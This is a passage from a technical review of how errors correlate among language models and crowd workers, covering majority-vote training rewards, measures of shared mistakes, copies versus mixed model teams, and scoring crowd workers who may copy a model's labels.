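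- Taking the majority answers from the original model, and never updating them, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented a collapse over three passes through the data. They could select these problems without true answers, by choosing those on which the original model agreed with itself most often.

The third remedy may only delay the collapse. On the easy problems, the reward quickly reached about 0.9 out of 1, so the model could gain little more by changing its answers. Keeping the majority answers fixed stops the model from changing its own answer key, but any mistakes in the key remain.

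### Looking for a second view in one model

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, try to make the two sides of the agreement less alike. In their first method, the model answers a question and a rephrased version of it, and the majority answer to each version is used as the answer key for the other. In the second, the answer key comes from a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights slowly follow those of the model being trained. A third method combines the two.

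The table shows accuracy on four mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B-Base, which they trained on the MATH problems.

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Slow-moving teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
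| Both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

The new methods beat ordinary majority voting by 1 to 5 percentage points on the first three tests, but did slightly worse on AIME 2024, the hardest. The largest improvements over the untrained model are on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. A model that already solved 72% of much harder problems probably knew how to solve most of these, so part of the improvement may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Zhang and colleagues also report that training remained stable where other methods collapsed.

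Stability and independence are different. Rephrasing can expose a mistake that depends on the wording, because the model will answer the two versions differently, but a mistake in its understanding of mathematics will affect both answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rephrasing doesn't fully separate the answer key from the model in training, so they introduce the teacher. But the teacher is an average of earlier versions of the same model. It reduces the reward for a sudden change of strategy, but preserves any misconception the model had from the start.

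Researchers still disagree about when rewards of this kind can replace true answers (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026). The paper cites other 2026 work on collapse and on majorities that displace a correct answer. It also cites evidence that accuracy can rise with spurious rewards, or because a model saw the test material in its original training. An improvement after training on agreement is therefore weak evidence that the agreement contained information about the truth, unless the experimenters also test a reward that contains none.

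## Measurements of shared error in language models and crowd work

The coin examples assume a particular amount of dependence between two reporters. Researchers measure how much real language models depend on each other by giving many of them the same questions, with known answers, and counting the mistakes they have in common.

### Matching wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

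Models that picked wrong options at random would give the same answer to 33% of these questions on Helm and 12.7% on Hugging Face, but the actual averages were 60% and 42.3%. One Helm pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

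They also estimated how the characteristics of a pair of models affect its rate of matching mistakes. On Hugging Face, a shared developer adds 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture adds 7.6. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate is 5 points higher. On Helm, which includes more of the leading commercial models, a shared developer adds only 2.2 points, while the same difference in accuracy adds 13.5. Two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore be less independent than an organiser expects.

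Random choice is an unrealistic baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that each Helm question has one tempting wrong option, and that any model that gets the question wrong chooses it 75% of the time, independently of the other models. Two models that both got a question wrong would then give the same answer about 60% of the time, which is the observed average, without having learned anything from each other or from the same text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how tempting the wrong answers are and how hard the questions are.

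Their third dataset consists of 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fit job descriptions. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret because an error here is the difference between a model's rating and a human's. If the human misjudges a résumé, both models' errors shift in the same direction. This alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 if the models' own errors were independent and varied as much as the human's.

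Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, which amounts to rewarding plain agreement with that model. Each model used as a judge in this way overstated the accuracy of models worse than itself, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of better models, because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge had answered incorrectly.

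### Adjusting for accuracy

Matching mistakes are only part of the dependence between two models, since they may also tend to go wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that covers both, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement their accuracy alone would produce:

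$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. It is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over the questions. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, depends on $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and on k, the number of options. It assumes that each model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 60% of the time on four-option questions should agree on 41% of them. If they agree on 60%, κ is 0.32. κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical,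 fully confident ones.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. On both of their question sets, κ was higher among the more accurate models.

However, κ doesn't separate a shared model from shared difficulty. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, two reporters who never copied agreed on 72.5% of cases, while their overall accuracy predicts 68%, which gives a κ of 0.14. Goel and colleagues found that κ was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder of the trend. This check isn't enough by itself, because in the example κ is zero within both the easy and the hard cases, and the whole 0.14 comes from mixing them.

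They also asked nine models to mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity (κ) and the mark. Much of this was because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, which had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

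Differences between models can also be useful in training, as the co-training theorems suggest. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two models had started out less alike. This relationship was much weaker, but still present, after they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

### Shared difficulty or a shared model

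*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, which together determine the probability of a correct answer. Any correlation that remains after accounting for both is evidence of something else the models share. On both leaderboards, allowing questions to differ in difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

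This doesn't prove that the models are nearly independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same misconception about a question, they all get it wrong, and the method classifies the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only the OpenAI models on Helm, almost all the correlation seemed to disappear. As they added other companies' models, the OpenAI models again appeared to be correlated, because some of the "hard" questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models. Similarly, 40 predictors of people's income that all used one method, random forests, looked independent until Jo and colleagues added predictors of other types.

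Dependence is therefore hardest to detect in the groups where it is strongest. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, Jo and colleagues found two clusters that seemed to reflect who built the models and how, rather than which subjects the models were good at. They conclude that some of the dependence there comes from shared origins, but they leave the question open for Helm.

They also prove that no analysis of this kind can settle the question without further assumptions. For any pattern of right and wrong answers, some hidden variable makes all the models independent. It can be the list of which models are right on each question, because once the list is known, every result is already determined. The features are a solution in the start-up example for the same reason. So an analyst has to decide in advance which kinds of variable count as innocent explanations.

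### Copies and mixed teams

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) directly compares copies of one model with groups of different models. It uses a version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. Each of the four players secretly follows one of two conventions. Under convention A, a hint about colour means "play the newest card it touches" and a hint about rank means "keep these cards". Convention B swaps these meanings. Each model read descriptions of both conventions and transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 games, then named every player's convention.

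Each player has three teammates, who must all work out that player's convention. Beaumaster and Schrater drew several answers from each model and calculated how often all three teammates would be wrong about the same player. The last column compares that frequency with what an item response model predicts from difficulty and accuracy alone. Values between 0.90 and 1.12 are consistent with no further dependence between their errors.

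| Who the three teammates are | One is wrong | All three are wrong | All three wrong if independent | Actual rate relative to the difficulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 36.9% | 17.8% | 5.0% | 0.92 |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.3% | 15.7% | 3.4% | 0.94 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.8% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 1.19 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.3% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 1.37 |
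| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.6% | 16.2% | 0.9% | 1.66 |
| Different models, drawn from the four Claude models | 25.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.02 |
| Different models, drawn from three Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini | 27.3% | 11.6% | 2.0% | 0.92 |

Three copies of the same Claude model were all wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4-mini, the ratio was 3.5. Differences in item difficulty explain most of this excess. For Opus 5.5, difficulty alone would make the rate 11.2 times the independent one, and the remaining factor of 1.66 is specific to the model.

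Mixing models removes the model-specific part of the shared error. A mistake that only Opus tends to make is unlikely to affect a Haiku teammate as well, so the last column returns to about 1. But the mixed teams still fail together six or seven times as often as they would if their errors were independent, because some players are hard for every model to read. Replacing one of the Claude models with GPT-5.4-mini only lowers the joint failure rate from 12.2% to 11.6%. Mixing is still useful, since both mixed teams fail together less often than any team of copies, including copies of more accurate models.

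This division depends partly on how difficulty is defined, however. The difficulty estimates come from the same five models, four of them from one company, so any misreading common to all five counts as difficulty. Some of this measured difficulty came from the prompt. About a quarter of the players had received no hint, so the transcript contained no evidence about their convention, and for most of them the models named A, which the prompt listed first. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the two definitions but kept the labels, the models still mostly defaulted to the label A.

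Sources that are conditionally independent given Y can also make joint mistakes more often than the independent rate. In the first start-up table, each source misjudges 15% of successes and 45% of failures, or 30% of all companies. Both sources misjudge the same 11.25% of companies, compared with the 9% expected if their errors were independent. In a more extreme case, reporters who always answer A are all wrong whenever the truth is B, but their mutual information reward is zero. The Hanabi ratios therefore don't measure how much too high the reward would be. Measuring that would require comparing the reports separately for players who follow A and players who follow B.

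For players who had received a hint, where the models had some evidence, better models gained surprisingly little from having three readers. The error rate of a single reader fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Opus 5.5, but the rate at which all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. Beaumaster and Schrater express this as an effective number of independent readers:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\ln P(\text{all three wrong})}{\ln P(\text{one wrong})}$$

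Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are equivalent to 1.64 independent readers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 are equivalent to 1.11. Opus is more accurate and makes fewer occasional mistakes that another copy could correct, so most of its remaining mistakes are ones that every copy makes. When Opus reasoned for 13 times as long, it was no more accurate about these players, and its three copies were equivalent to 1.10 readers.

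Beaumaster and Schrater found that people share mistakes too, using three existing datasets in which thousands of people classified small images, identified the emotion in video clips or forecast world events. Groups of three were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their mistakes were independent for the images, and 2.7 times as often for the other two datasets. In the forecasting data, people who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training, after adjusting for accuracy and question difficulty. Pairs on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were both wrong 15% more often than pairs from different teams. Because people may not have joined teams at random, this doesn't prove that seeing the forecasts caused the shared mistakes.

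A shared model does little harm if the copies have separate evidence and interpret it correctly. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave three copies of a model separate sensor readings about a machine, each right 70% of the time, and the result of an inspection that all three could see. The readings were independent given the machine's state and the inspection. A formula that counts the shared inspection only once combined the copies' forecasts into exactly the right probability for all 32 possible sets of evidence, with either of two Qwen models. The task was artificial and the prompt contained everything relevant, so the copies had no misconception from training to share.

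### Questions with and without answers

An organiser with an answer key can measure how much information the reports share once Y is fixed, but she can't tell from this measurement whether the cause is difficulty, the prompt or a shared misconception. All of these can increase the reward, so she needs to know the cause only when deciding what to do about it. Using a different model can help with a misconception that only one model has, but not with a question that gives every model too little evidence.

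Without the answers, she can't measure even the total, because shared mistakes can look the same as greater accuracy. She can only measure the dependence where she has answers and assume that it is similar on the other questions.

The Hanabi results give a reason to doubt that assumption. The copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong at once about 9% of the players who had received a hint, and the overall figures imply a rate of roughly 38% for the quarter who hadn't. An organiser who tested the copies only where there was evidence would greatly underestimate how often they fail together elsewhere. Evidence is probably more often thin on questions that nobody can check.

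### Crowd workers who consult a model

Human reporters can share a language model too, and many crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, have used one. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text. They caution that the estimate may not apply to tasks for which a model is less convenient.

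A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the prevalence of language model use at around 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copying and pasting, cut this by about half. The summaries written with a model were good but resembled each other, as one would expect if the workers had a common source. But summaries from workers who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the essential keywords.

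These estimates are three years old, and AI agents can now complete surveys without a worker's involvement. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine such agents in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. The researchers cite estimates that these agents are still rare on most crowdwork platforms, but found that cost is no longer much of a barrier. Three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity, and the cheapest commercial ones cost about four or five cents per survey. Human participants earned £0.75 for the same survey.

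Each of the nine agents failed at least one check for automated responses, but no single check caught them all. Written answers gave the clearest sign, since every agent's answers differed markedly from those of 3,242 people. This doesn't help an organiser whose workers only choose among fixed options, because a worker who asks a model whether a comment is offensive and then clicks "yes" leaves no text to examine.

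### Scoring workers on what the model lacks

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) handles this case by conditioning on the easily obtained signal. The requester, who posts the tasks, has a language model label the same questions and groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, workers are scored with a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which is agreement on the same question minus agreement across questions. A worker who copied the requester's labels exactly would give the same answer throughout a group and so score zero. Honest workers earn an amount proportional to the absolute-difference version of f-mutual information between their labels, given the model's labels.

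Zhang and colleagues assume that a worker's own judgement is related to a model's label only through the truth. They then need the requester's label to account for what the workers' models have in common. For a guarantee against every form of cheating, there are two conditions:

- Once the requester's label is known, a label that a worker gets from a model says almost nothing more about the truth.
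- Once the truth is also known, the labels that two workers get from models are almost independent.

These conditions must hold almost exactly for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. For yes-or-no questions, if every probability in them is within one percentage point of exact independence, cheating could still raise the score by up to 0.28 under the theorem's bound. In the coin example, honest readers would score only 0.23 on the same scale once the organiser conditions on S, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

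A weaker condition is enough for what Zhang and colleagues call naive cheating, in which a worker decides whether to work on each question without first forming a judgement about it, and copies a model or guesses on the rest. The theorem then requires only that, given the requester's label, two honest workers' answers share more information than two model labels do, and more than a model label and an honest worker's answer do. This result doesn't cover a worker who does the work and then combines her answer with the model's, for instance by answering "yes" if either answer is yes.

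They tested these conditions on two sets of human judgements. In the first, workers on Mechanical Turk labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the second, people compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers and rated which was better on a five-point scale. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labelled everything three times, so that one set could stand in for the requester's labels and the others for cheating workers' labels.

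The stronger conditions generally failed. Even when the requester and the worker used the same model, a second sample from it was still related to human labels after conditioning on the first. The weaker condition generally held when both used the same model. In the second dataset, GPT-4's labels shared more information with a human's labels than two human experts' labels shared with each other, but conditioning on a separate set of GPT-4 labels reversed this.

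To test how well the scores detect cheaters, Zhang and colleagues replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Some always reported GPT-4's label, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, averaged over different mixtures of cheaters. An uninformative score would give a probability of 0.5.

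| Task | Plain agreement | Agreement minus agreement across questions | Maximum likelihood | Conditioned on GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

For the comments, conditioning improved only slightly on the unconditioned score in the second column. The advantage was large for the comparisons of chatbot answers, where GPT-4 agreed with people most closely. In the worst tenth of the mixtures for these comparisons, the unconditioned score fell to 0.43 or lower, meaning it ranked cheaters above honest workers more often than not. The corresponding figure with conditioning was 0.77. The unconditioned methods worked well when few workers copied GPT-4 and got worse as that share rose towards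 20%. The requester could usually do better than the unconditioned score with labels for only half of the questions.

These tests treat all the original workers as honest, although Zhang and colleagues point out that some of them may have cheated too. The simulated cheaters also never combined a model's answer with their own judgement, as people who use a model for help probably often do.

The results in the table also depend on the requester knowing which model the cheaters used. When Zhang and colleagues conditioned on a different model's labels, the cheaters' labels often remained much more closely related to human labels than random answers would be. The weaker condition may then fail, in which case honest work is no longer guaranteed to score higher. An imperfect proxy for S had the same effect in the coin example.

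A requester who doesn't know which model to condition on could use the labels of several at once, but she would soon have too little data in each group. Five models that each answer yes or no divide the questions into as many as 32 groups. The workers who labelled comments saw 73 each on average, so with 32 groups she would have about two comments per group for comparing one worker with another.
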